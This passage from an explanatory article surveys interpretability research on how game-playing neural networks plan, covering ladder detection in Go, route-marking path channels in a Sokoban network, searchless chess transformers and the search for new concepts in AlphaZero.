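Channel 118 seems to register a stone in the path a ladder would take, whether or not there is a ladder, which is closer to a heuristic than to look-ahead. When the experimenter moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the channel's activations hardly changed, although the network's preferred moves did. Some other part of the network must recognise the ladder and combine that with the presence of the stone in its path, but the study did not find it. The study also did not fully explain how channel 118 gets its values. It found 154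 earlier components that feed the channel, but together they accounted for only about 40% of its effect. The main analysis covered ladders running in one of the four diagonal directions, with simple breakers and two starting lengths. Leela Zero was much worse at judging shorter and longer ladders.

### Would a strong player find anything new?

The ladder study recovered part of a beginner's tactic, and most club players would find the mate on h7. The best candidate for something new is a middlegame position in which Lin and colleagues say only a knight sacrifice on e5 keeps White's advantage. BT4 ranks the sacrifice first, with 42.7%. Lin and colleagues note that even their rater whose chess rating is above 2100 might miss it and develop the bishop to g2 instead.

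The pathway represents the sacrifice as opening the d-file for White's rook, preparing a queen check on f7, helping the bishop come to g2, and taking the knight out of range of Black's bishop on b7. The pathway also includes a likely reply by Black's queen. A strong player would recognise all of these reasons once someone had pointed out the move, but would find it harder to see that together they justify giving up a knight. The pathway doesn't show how the network weighs these reasons against the lost knight, which is what a player would most want to learn.

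Combinations of this kind may be hard to put into words. To help people learn from KataGo, *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) split the value head's output into the effects of particular groups of stones. Most of the effects it found depended on many stones at once, which makes them hard to state as principles a player could use.

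## How does a Sokoban network form and revise its plans?

Chess is an awkward game for studying plans because the opponent can disrupt any of them and Leela has no memory to carry one from turn to turn. Sokoban has no opponent, a push always has the same effect, and the networks that play it are small. The most thoroughly analyzed Sokoban network has about 1% as many weights as the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied.

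### The puzzle and the network

Levels used in research usually have four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid surrounded by walls. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it. If a wall or another box is behind the box, neither the player nor the box moves. A box can get stuck in a corner, or block a narrow corridor and cut the player off from everything beyond it. An early move can therefore make a level unsolvable long before the player runs into the consequences.

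The Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, has a memory in the shape of the board. LSTM stands for long short-term memory, a design in which learned gates control what stays in memory. Each of the DRC's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a map with one value per square. The layers are convolutional, which means they combine the values on a square and its eight neighbours using a small grid of learned weights called a kernel. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

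The DRC learned from rewards alone, without being given a search procedure or a model of the game that computes the board resulting from a push. In one typical version, it earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

### What extra time does

In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez and colleagues asked whether such a network could learn to plan. They judged planning by its effects, expecting a planner to cope with unfamiliar levels, learn from limited data and do better with more time. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels. Networks designed for planning did worse. One that simulates futures with a model solved 84%, and one structured like a search tree solved 57%. But a large convolutional network with no memory solved 96%, so a high score alone is weak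 evidence of planning.

Giving the network extra time to compute was a more informative test. Guez and colleagues froze the player for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the board stayed the same while the network kept computing. They used medium-difficulty levels that a weaker DRC had failed to solve in ten attempts each. The extra steps improved the network's results by about 5% but did not help a recurrent network without the board-shaped memory.

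A heuristic would not benefit from processing the same board again, so something in the DRC's memory must improve while the player waits. Guez and colleagues could not tell what improved because they measured only behaviour.

### Walking in circles

Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI studied this question in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, first posted in July 2024, using a DRC with 1,285,125 weights. Freezing the player for six steps raised the network's success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, while freezing it for more than 16 led to a slight decline. Levels with long solutions benefited most. On levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

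Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the player often walks in a loop back to its starting square without touching a box. The player loses 0.1 points with each step, and the loop leaves the puzzle unchanged. They call this pacing, and argue that it gives the network time to improve its plan.

Most of the 13,702 loops recorded on medium levels began within the first five steps. Freezing the player for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early loops. In another test, the player was frozen just before a loop for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for 30 steps or more, so standing still evidently served the same purpose as walking around.

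The researchers also trained new networks with an extra action that does nothing and carries a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller they made this penalty, the more often the trained networks used the action, while the total time spent looping and waiting stayed about the same. This is hard to explain if the loops are mostly accidental. Some loops probably are accidental, and the researchers excluded the endless circling that begins once the last box is in place or the level has become unsolvable.

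The network may pace without representing its own need for time. A probe for whether the player was currently in a loop performed poorly. Training may have favoured harmless moves in positions where the plan is still weak.

### Arrows on the board

To find the plan, researchers had to guess what form it would take. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) guessed that the network stores its plan square by square. They defined two concepts for each square. The first is the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the second is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either can also have the value "never". Drawn as arrows on the board, these directions trace the routes of the player and the boxes.

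The researchers trained their own DRC, which solved 97.3% of new levels, and ran it on 3,000 levels to collect data for their probes. Each probe sees only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, and has 160 weights to choose between four directions and "never". They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The probe on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for box pushes in each direction, and about 0.82 for the player's steps. The contents of a single square on the raw board give a probe almost no information, so the researchers also gave both kinds of probe a three-by-three patch of squares. The probes on the network then scored about 0.93 for box pushes, compared with about 0.41 for those on the raw board.

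They also tested whether the network instead stores a numbered list of actions, such as "left in three moves' time". Probes for those actions did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, even though they used a layer's activations for the whole board and had 10,240 weights. The plan is therefore closer to a route marked on the board than to a list of instructions.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar arrows in their network. Their probe could predict over 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. It also showed that the player tends to pace when its plan is poor, and that the plan improves faster during pacing. On hard levels, the probe's F1 score averaged 0.51 at the start of a loop, compared with 0.68 at the same point in levels without one. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 outside them.

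### Plans that form and change

When a probe runs after every tick, the arrows appear a few at a time. In one level described by Bush and colleagues, the first arrows lead a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This is the shortest route, but the box would block the corridor and cut the player off from another box. Over the next few ticks, arrows for a longer route replace these. In another level, the arrows at first lead two boxes to the same target. One of the boxes can't reach any other target, and by the fifth tick the arrows lead the other box elsewhere.

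Other examples involve boards the network never saw in training. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the arrows moved to a new route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows sometimes switched to it and sometimes stayed on the old route. Arrows also formed on boards with no player, though on some of these they later faded.

These are selected examples, mostly from levels designed to make the plans easy to see, so they don't show how often such corrections happen. In a more systematic test, the researchers froze the player for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, and the arrows became steadily more accurate during the 15 extra ticks.

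They also built levels with one box and target at the far end of a corridor and a second box next to a second target at the entrance. The obvious first push puts the second box on its target and closes the corridor. With a two-square corridor, the network solved at least half of the levels without extra time, but with a 14-square corridor it needed three frozen steps to solve that many. During those steps, the arrows extended from the far end of the corridor toward the entrance, and the planned first push changed once they reached it. A general preference for caution wouldn't explain why the delay depends on the corridor's length.

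### Sending the player the long way round

To check that the network uses the arrows, Bush and colleagues changed them by steering. They added a probe's weights for one class, such as "right" or "never", to the activations on a single square.

The researchers made 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 more with a short and a long route for one box. The trained network normally takes the short route. They added "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and added an arrow at the start of the long route until the player or the box had set off along it. They counted the test as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random lists of similar size.

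| Layer changed | Player takes long path | Random comparison | Box takes long route | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

For the player, results varied widely between random lists, so a few did well by chance. The trained lists worked far more consistently. Much of the effect on the player's path came from marking the short path as "never". Without those marks, the success rate dropped sharply for the player and less for the boxes.

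The method can also improve play. Without extra time, the network solved none of 200 levels where the obvious push would block a corridor. Adding one arrow, for the player's step into the corridor, often led it to push the box out of the way and solve the level, replacing several steps of computation. Jenner's team had no result of this kind for Leela.

Edits to the plan succeeded less often on ordinary difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues edited single arrows there, adding just enough of a vector to the network's activations to raise the probe's reading to a chosen level. The box followed the new arrow in 49.3% of cases. It usually failed to follow when the push would have created an obvious dead end. The figure rose to 82.5% when success with any of the three alternative directions counted. The player followed its own edited arrows in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the looser count.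 The boxes' routes therefore seem to be the main plan, and the player's path mostly follows from them.

### Working from both ends

In many of Bush and colleagues' examples, arrows grow forwards from a box and backwards from a target until they meet. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it can greatly shorten a search. If every position offers three sensible pushes and the solution takes ten, a search from one end has to consider up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences, while two searches of five pushes each consider at most 2 × 3⁵, or 486. The DRC saves time for a different reason. It can extend many routes in the same tick, but information spreads only one square per convolution, so building a route from both ends takes about half as long.

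The method suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start. A chess player rarely knows the exact position to work back from, and AlphaZero's MCTS searches only forwards.

Recurrence doesn't seem necessary for this kind of plan. Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence of planning in a network without recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues also probed a non-recurrent Sokoban network and predicted its box pushes with an F1 score of 0.845. That network has no memory, so it computes the whole plan again at each move, mostly in its early and middle layers, and the plan doesn't improve as the game goes on. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary evidence of planning in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, a simplified version of the arcade game.

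### The channels that hold the route

A probe can find a plan without explaining how the network makes it. The FAR.AI team addressed that question in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, first posted in June 2025. They inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers and found that many of them directly represent the directions of planned movements, so the team could read them without a probe. For example, in a path channel for pushes to the right, a strong activation on a square means that the player will push a box right from there.

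Researchers counted 20 channels in the network for box moves, 10 for player moves and 29 that combine several directions. Some channels are short-term and cover roughly the next ten steps, while others are long-term and hold moves up to 50 steps away. This division is useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, and the short-term channel then takes it over.

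To check these labels, the researchers erased the stored value of chosen channels and let the network recompute it from the current board alone. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to the number of channels erased. Direct edits to the box channels changed the next move as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more often than edits made with the earlier probes. For the player's channels, the figure was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had picked up other channels that merely tend to be active at the same time.

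Three kinds of kernel build the route. The first kind takes the board as input and starts short pieces of a path next to boxes, targets and the player. Extension kernels then lengthen each piece one square at a time, straight ahead or round a corner. The weights for going straight are larger, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue straight. The third kind connects the channels for different directions, so that each channel weakens the others on the same square.

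### One small level by hand

Take a level with one box and one target, and name its squares as in chess:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | box | floor | floor |
| 2 | floor | wall | floor |
| 1 | floor | floor | target |

A strip of floor runs along the left side and the top, which lets the player get behind the box. The player starts just above a3 and can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a level of this type. The version below keeps only two maps, one for pushes down and one for pushes right, and its values are made up.

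First, the kernels that read the board activate a3 in both maps, because the box is there and could move right or down. They also activate the squares from which one push would reach the target: b1 in the map for pushes right and c2 in the map for pushes down.

Next, the extension kernels lengthen all four pieces. A push down from a3 moves the box to a2, so a2 becomes active in the "down" map. A push right from a3 moves it to b3, so b3 becomes active in the "right" map. The other two pieces grow backwards from the target. A box can reach b1 by a push right from a1, so a1 becomes active in the "right" map, and it can reach c2 by a push down from c3, so c3 becomes active in the "down" map.

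A push down from a2 brings the box to a1, where the "right" map is already active. This now completes one route, which goes down from a3 and a2, then right from a1 and b1. The other route goes right from a3 and b3, then down from c3 and c2. The kernels for corners pass activation between the two maps, so each complete route strengthens its own first push on a3.

The two maps now compete on a3. Suppose "down" has a value of 1.0 there and "right" has 0.9, and that each update doubles a map's own value and subtracts the other's. The values become 1.1 and 0.8, then 1.4 and 0.5, then 2.3 and −0.4. The gap triples each time, and after three updates only "down" is still positive. The rest of the other route fades too. In the real network, "down" wins such ties because its channel reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does. When the researchers zeroed the kernels between the two directions,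 both routes stayed active.

The network still has to turn the box's route into moves for the player. To push the box down from a3, the player must step down from the square above. The player's channels therefore copy the box's route, shifted by one square, and add a path for walking between pushes. Other channels copy the arrow on the player's square to every square of the board, and the last stage of the network converts it into the next action. After the push, the kernels that take the board as input cancel the arrow the player just used. The player pushes down once more, walks round to the left of a1 and pushes right twice.

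### How a dead end disappears

Suppose c2 is a wall too. The kernels that read the board then put a negative value on c2 in the "down" map. The extension kernels carry negative values along a path as they do positive ones, so this value passes from c2 to c3, then into the "right" map on b3 and finally a3. There it lowers the value of the blocked route's first push, and the route through a1 wins even if its value was slightly lower at first.

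Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a larger level. A path growing backwards from the target passed the correct turning, turned at one wall and ran into a second. Negative values then spread back along this path, and a new path grew from the correct turning. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network's final route went through that wall.

They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan suddenly lost more than half its strength next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive preserved the plan in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels also come from the competition between directions and from rules against obvious dead ends.

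The pattern in which directions suppress each other was already in place after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. Four more networks with different random starting weights developed similar channels and kernels.

### Does the network search?

The network clearly has a plan, but whether it also carries out learned search is less certain. Bush and colleagues think it does, because it extends routes, drops bad ones and keeps better ones. In their first study, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search by generating complete plans, giving each a value and choosing the best. They found no representation of the value of each plan, and the number of extra steps a level needed was only weakly related to how many positions a standard search algorithm examined.

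The network compares routes only by the strength of their activations, which doesn't measure how good the whole route is. Researchers showed this in a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, stopping each one two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, because its activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route stopped three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. It normally chooses short routes because they join up sooner, although the training reward penalises every step.

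### When the level is too large

Convolution works on a board of any size, but the last stage of the DRC accepts only the size used in training. For larger levels, the FAR.AI team replaced that stage with a probe of 135 weights that reads the next action from the final layer. On medium levels, the probe agreed with the original stage about 78% of the time. With the probe and no further training, the network solved 64 of 484 human-made levels that were both taller and wider than the training levels.

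The network failed on some levels that are long but simple. In one type, the player must push boxes through zigzag lanes. The network solved these levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on every larger one, no matter how much extra time it had.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* attributes this to the activation weakening as the route gets longer. On a very large board, it fades after 10 to 15 squares. If each extension passed on 90% of the strength, about 21% would be left after 15 squares and 4% after 30. In training, boxes and targets were never far enough apart for the fading to matter.

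The researchers then multiplied the weights that maintain and update the network's memory by 1.2. In the example, this raises the 90% to 108%, so the signal no longer fades. The altered network solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of the level with the wrong turning, which the original network had solved only at 20 by 20. On still larger boards, the plan faded again. Taufeeque and colleagues mention a factor of 1.4 in one place, but in their detailed results the network solved the 40-by-40 level with a factor of 1.2. With 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop on that level and other activations changed chaotically, which suggests that stronger weights also sustain wrong routes.

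This repair is some of the best evidence for the whole account, because the researchers knew where the plan was, saw it fade, and changed the weights that sustain it. Multiplying all the network's weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, didn't work as well.

### What is still missing

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as partial. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, although these seem to matter little. They also don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, which it sometimes does halfway through a route to save walking. The arrows alone wouldn't explain this, because they show the routes but not their order. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The detailed account covers only one network design and one game, in which the plan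 happens to fit neatly onto the squares of the board.

Even so, this is a fuller explanation than anyone has given for a chess network. It covers how the plan starts and grows, why parts of it disappear, and how it becomes a move. The evidence for look-ahead in chess networks concerns a few future moves and some of the attention heads that connect them.

But Sokoban networks are not superhuman. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* tested FAR.AI's network on sets of levels made by people. The network solved 86.9% of a set designed for children, 31% of a popular set called Microban, and none of the 50 levels in a set called Sokoban. Most levels in that last set are larger than the ones the network trained on, which makes the test a little unfair, but it also failed all 40 levels in another set that were no larger than its training levels. In one simple level, it kept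 trying to push two boxes onto the same target. A conventional search program found the shortest solutions to the research levels in at most 15 minutes each.

A person who reads the arrows learns how to solve one level, which they could probably have solved anyway. The general method, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, was in textbooks long before the network learned it. In Sokoban, researchers can read a plan out of a network, edit it and explain much of how it forms, but the plans they have read so far contain nothing new to human players.

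## Do these networks hold long-range strategic plans or only short calculations?

A Sokoban network can hold a route of up to 50 steps, but Sokoban has no opponent who could block it. Chess and Go players do face an opponent, and much of what they call strategy consists of aims they pursue over many moves while responding to the other side. The look-ahead that researchers have measured in Leela covers a few moves in positions with a forced win. Strong players can already calculate such lines, so they would have more to learn from a network that also held longer aims.

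### Calculations and plans

A tactical calculation is a short line of specific, mostly forced moves. In the knight sacrifice on g6, White gives check, Black has to capture, and the rook gives mate. The moves work in only one order, and the line would fail if Black had one extra defence.

A strategic plan lasts over many turns, has an aim that many move orders could achieve, and survives the opponent's replies. Suppose White has a knight on f3, and no Black pawn can attack d5. A knight on d5 would be hard to drive away and could hamper Black for the rest of the game. White can bring it there through d2, f1 and e3, or through e1, c2 and b4. If Black makes a threat along the way, White can deal with it and then continue. White doesn't have to predict Black's next four moves to see that the plan is good.

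Length alone doesn't make a line strategic. A ladder in Go can zigzag across the whole board, but nearly every move in it is forced, so it is a long calculation. The evidence from the three games compares as follows:

| Game and network | Horizon | Abstraction | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Leela) | Clear for the third move, faint for the seventh | Landing squares in one forced line | Untested; no activations carry over between turns |
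| Go (Leela Zero) | Ladders, which can cross the board | A signal for a stone in a ladder's path | Untested; no activations carry over between turns |
| Sokoban (DRC) | Up to 50 steps | Routes over particular squares, with the order of the boxes left open | The network keeps the plan in memory and revises it |

The plans found in Sokoban networks come closest to strategy, because they last and don't fix every move in advance. But Sokoban has no opponent, so researchers can't use it to test whether such a plan would last when an opponent works against it.

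### Why the chess evidence leans towards tactics

A researcher can patch the square of a future move only if they know which move to expect. Jenner et al. and Cruz therefore used puzzles with a single winning move. In a quiet position, White may have five reasonable moves and Black a dozen replies to each. The knight on f3 might reach d5 in four moves or in nine, by more than one route. Patching the landing square of the expected third move could find nothing even if the network represented d5 as the knight's destination. The lack of evidence for long plans in chess networks is therefore only weak evidence that such plans don't exist.

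The sparse features that Lin and colleagues verified are biased in a similar way, because the rules for checking their labels apply to single positions. A rule for "White intends to bring this knight to d5" is much harder to write, because checking that label depends on what White does later.

A better reason for doubt is that these chess networks are feed-forward: they keep no activations after a move, so they have to rebuild any plan on the next turn. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can go wrong in a network that plays without search. In one game, the network could have forced mate in three moves (counting only its own) with a knight check on h6, but it gave check on d6 instead, which led to mate in five. It put both moves in its highest category of winning chances, so its rating did not favor the faster mate.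 On the next turn it could switch to yet another winning line. Repeated switching raises the risk of a draw or even a loss, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever the network rated all of them at least 99% winning.

However, a network that rebuilds its plan every turn could keep arriving at the same one. A strong player who takes over someone else's game can often see from the board what the first player was planning. If d5 is still the best square for the knight, a network that worked this out on one turn could work it out again on the next.

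Jenner and colleagues retrained Leela without the seven previous positions it usually receives as input, and it plays just as well, although those positions might show where a knight has been heading. Past positions do help predict human moves. Monroe and colleagues report that a small Maia-3 network predicted 54.0% of moves from the current board alone and 55.4% with seven earlier positions, while adding another 24 positions brought no further improvement. The gain was largest for weak players. If it came mainly from following long plans, one might expect it to be largest for strong players, although their plans may also be easier to infer from the current board.

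### Strategy as evaluation

The best argument that these networks have strategic knowledge is that the value head can learn which positions are good in the long run without representing a plan of future moves. It learns from the results of games, which may come fifty moves after the position it evaluates. If a knight on d5 tends to win games, for reasons that take thirty moves to appear, training will raise the value of positions with a knight there.

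With a perfect evaluation, a player would hardly need plans. Let V(s) be the result of best play from position s, seen by the player to move, and let s·a be the position after move a. Then

V(s) = max over all legal moves a of −V(s·a)

The minus sign is needed because the opponent moves next. A player who tries each legal move once and picks the one that leaves the opponent worst off will never turn a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. But this player could still move from one winning position to another without finishing the game, a problem Ruoss and colleagues encountered.

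An imperfect evaluation can also produce play that looks planned. In an invented example, a value head rates White's position at 0.10 with the knight on f3, 0.11 with it on d2, 0.13 on f1, 0.16 on e3 and 0.22 on d5. A player who always picks the move with the highest value will take the knight along this route to d5. If Black makes a threat, meeting it will have the highest value for a turn, and then the knight will move on. An observer would see an aim that persists through Black's replies, although the player only compares positions one move away.

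Preferences in the policy head could have the same effect. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports a preference in Leela's late layers for cautious moves that reduce the opponent's threats. Such a preference, applied on every turn, would shape a whole game even if the network did not represent how the game would develop.

Lin and colleagues found two features in the last layer of BT4 that seem to express an overall judgement of the position. One tends to be active all over the board when the network's value for the position is above 0.8, and the other when it is below −0.8. These descriptions fit 89.9% of the first feature's activations and 83.1% of the second's. But the features only indicate that a position is very good or very bad, without showing why.

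The first steps of the knight's journey are harder to explain by evaluation. A knight on f1 is usually badly placed, so a value head that scored knights only by their current square would rate the move to f1 as a step backwards. To rate it as progress, the value head has to count the knight's ability to reach d5, which requires information about d5 and the route there. Evaluation and planning then begin to overlap, but they can still be distinguished by whether the network represents d5 specifically as the destination before the knight arrives.

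### A strong player built from evaluation

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network that comes close to playing by evaluation alone. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position, estimating the moving player's chances of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

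Their largest network is a transformer with 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It reads the position as a string of 77 characters, followed by one candidate move. Its output is a probability for each of 128 equal ranges of winning chances, from 0% to 100%. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move and takes the one with the highest average:

chosen move = the a that maximises Σᵢ zᵢ · P(zᵢ | s, a)

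Here zᵢ is the winning chance that range i stands for, and P is the network's probability for that range. No procedure outside the network checks the opponent's replies.

The program reached a blitz rating of 2895 on Lichess in 174 games against people, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions, so the network doesn't have to finish the game, and that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Ratings earned against people and against programs may also not be comparable. Blitz favors the network, since people would play better with more time and the network would not.

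Players of National Master strength and above examined some of the network's games. They described an aggressive style, with frequent sacrifices of material for long-term gain, and judged one sacrifice of a rook for a lesser piece to be correct. The network had learned from Stockfish's numerical estimates for single moves, which included no plans or continuations, so such training can produce play that experts recognise as strategic. The network may still look ahead internally, because the estimates came from Stockfish's search and a network might learn to imitate part of that search. The experts' comments are also impressions of selected games.

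In another game, the network strongly favoured capturing on b4 with a rook and rated Black's position as better. Stockfish disagreed, and the experts later agreed with Stockfish. One move later, the network's evaluation had reversed. This is consistent with a network that evaluates each position afresh, though a lasting plan could also fail in this way.

The judgement is also less reliable in unfamiliar positions. A smaller version with 9 million parameters was rated 2054 against other programs in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Chess960, where the starting position is random.

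### Where play without search stands now

Leela Chess Zero's developers replied in February 2024 that their own networks were stronger. *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* reports their tests of several networks on 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. They took DeepMind's scores from its paper and copied its method of evaluating every legal move once. The newest Leela networks scored clearly higher than the 270-million-parameter transformer. BT4 did so even when it played the policy head's first choice, which the developers estimate usually lowers performance on such puzzles by about 150 Elo points.

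Puzzle results are weak evidence about quiet play, so this reply doesn't settle which network has the better strategic judgement. The later version of Ruoss and colleagues' paper adds Leela to its tournament of full games. A Leela network without MCTS was rated 2418 when it chose moves by value and 2292 when it chose them by policy, compared with 2299 for DeepMind's transformer. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela's networks are stronger.

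In 2026, Monroe and colleagues reported that a Chessformer network with 191 million parameters was rated 2466 when choosing moves by value and 2374 when choosing by policy, on a scale that fixes DeepMind's transformer at 2299. Choosing a move by policy takes only one forward pass and less than a fiftieth of the computation that DeepMind's transformer uses. Search still adds a great deal, raising the rating of the Leela network in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament from 2418 to 2858 with 400 visits per move.

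In both tournaments, the same Leela network played better when choosing moves by value than by policy. This is consistent with much of its strategic knowledge being in the value head, but the comparison favors choosing by value, which uses about 20 forward passes for an average position. It also has the network evaluate the board after each candidate move, which adds one step of look-ahead from outside the network.

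### Searching for planning features

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) looked directly for features connected with plans. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder, but it rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active features instead of reproducing the layer's output. Poupart trained one on pairs of continuations from the same Leela position, one better and one worse. The idea extends *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, which used whole lines of play to draw concepts from AlphaZero.

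For each line, the autoencoder receives the activations for the starting position together with those for a position further along. It divides its features into a common group c and a differentiating group d. Besides the usual penalties for inaccuracy and for too many active features, training reduces

|c⁺ − c⁻| + |d⁺ ⊙ d⁻|

where + marks the better line and − the worse one. The first term pushes the common features towards the same values in both lines. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the features one by one, so the second term penalises any differentiating feature that is active in both. Ideally, the d group would end up with whatever makes one line better than the other.

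The training positions came from about 20,000 games between chess programs. Poupart's autoencoder had 2,048 features, about 73 of them active at once, and accounted for 81% of the variation in the activations. In examples Poupart chose by hand, one feature seemed to mark safe squares for the king and ways to protect pieces, and another seemed to mark threats by rooks. Other features responded mainly to one square, such as a1, or to a single line of play, which makes them closer to entries in a lookup table than to general ideas.

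The separation between the groups was weak. A probe used the features to classify positions as coming from a better or a worse line. Its F1 score was 0.566 with the differentiating features and 0.537 with the common ones, while random guessing would score about 0.5. Poupart writes that the common features did better, but the paper's figures show the reverse. Poupart also didn't remove or strengthen any feature to see whether Leela's moves changed.

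Even a much higher score would not show that the network plans ahead, because it had been given the later position as input. A feature that is active there describes where the line leads. To count as part of a plan, the feature would have to be active in the position where the line begins and influence the first move.

### Following one aim through a game

The closest work on quieter positions is by Lomasov and colleagues, who probed DeepMind's transformer for themes such as knight outposts (squares like d5 in the example). Their ordinary chess positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions sorted by theme by experts. But each position is separate from the others, and a probe that detects an outpost doesn't show that the network plans to use it, or that it will still have that plan five moves later.

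No published study seems to have tracked a strategic feature through successive moves of a game and then removed it, so the experiment that could settle the question is still a proposal. It would start with quiet positions in which a knight could head for an outpost on d5 but has other sensible moves. Leela would play these out without MCTS. Researchers would then train a probe or search sparse features to find a signal at d5 that predicts whether the knight will go there. The signal would have to predict this better than a probe trained only on the raw board. It would also have to distinguish games in which Leela headed for d5 from games in which it didn't use an equally good outpost, since otherwise it might only detect the outpost.

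They would then follow the feature from move to move. If it represents an aim, it should stay active whether the knight travels through d2 and f1 or through e1 and c2. It should also stay active during a turn spent meeting a threat, and fade if Black makes d5 useless. The feature would have to reappear after every move. Running the version of the network that sees only the current board would show whether the position alone is enough to bring it back.

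The last step is to remove the feature while the knight is still far from d5. If Leela represents d5 as the knight's destination, it should stop moving the knight toward d5, while its play in unrelated tactical positions should stay about the same. Adding the feature on another suitable square, such as f5, should make Leela move the knight there instead. If Leela only encodes which squares are generally good for knights, removing information about d5 while the knight is on f3 should hardly affect the knight's next move.

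Researchers should also check the value of positions in which the knight already stands on d5. If removing the feature lowers that value just as much, the feature probably represents how good the square is, and evaluation alone may explain the knight's journey. If that value stays the same but the knight no longer makes the journey, evaluation would be a poor explanation, and Leela would have a strategic aim that researchers could detect before it appeared on the board.

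## How were concepts that humans lack searched for in AlphaZero?

The experiments on chess networks described so far mostly begin with something people already know, such as the solution to a puzzle or the concept of a knight outpost. This makes the results easy to check, but it can only find ideas that somebody thought to look for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) started instead from AlphaZero's preferences between lines of play and looked for directions in its activations that could explain them. They applied two automatic filters to these directions, then showed four grandmasters positions illustrating some of those that passed. The work first appeared in October 2023 as *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025),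 explains many of the steps in more detail.

### Two overlapping sets

Schut and colleagues represent chess knowledge as two overlapping circles, M for the machine's and H for humans'. The bishop pair is in the overlap because people have a name for it and probes can read it from AlphaZero. The researchers wanted to find the part of M outside H, written M − H. Their example from Go is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which surprised Lee and the commentators.

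They also count new combinations of familiar ideas as part of M − H, so a new concept in their sense may consist entirely of ideas a grandmaster already knows. They exclude strength that comes purely from calculating more positions.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* defines a concept as "a unit of knowledge". "Knowledge" means that the concept is useful, which is tested by teaching it to another player. "Unit" means that it contains nothing superfluous, which the method tries to ensure by using as few activations as possible. In practice, a concept is a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each of the layer's activations z by its weight and adding the results gives the score v · z, which measures how strongly a position shows the concept.

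### Positions where two strong versions disagree

The search began with 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself from a wide range of standard openings. The researchers then compared two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, both already better than any human and 75 Elo points apart. By the usual Elo formula, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one, though Schut gives 68%.

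The researchers kept a position only if the policy heads of the two versions preferred different moves and the difference mattered to the stronger version's evaluation. That left 3,974 positions, or about three per game. Any difference between the two versions must come from what AlphaZero learned late in training, which the researchers hoped would include ideas beyond human chess.

However, how late AlphaZero learned a concept is only a rough guide to whether the concept is new to humans. AlphaZero did not learn the openings in the order humanity did, and it may have been slow to learn something every master knows. Two versions can also disagree by chance, as the separate training runs did over the Ruy Lopez. The condition on the evaluation should remove many cases where both moves are about equally good.

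### A chosen line and a worse one

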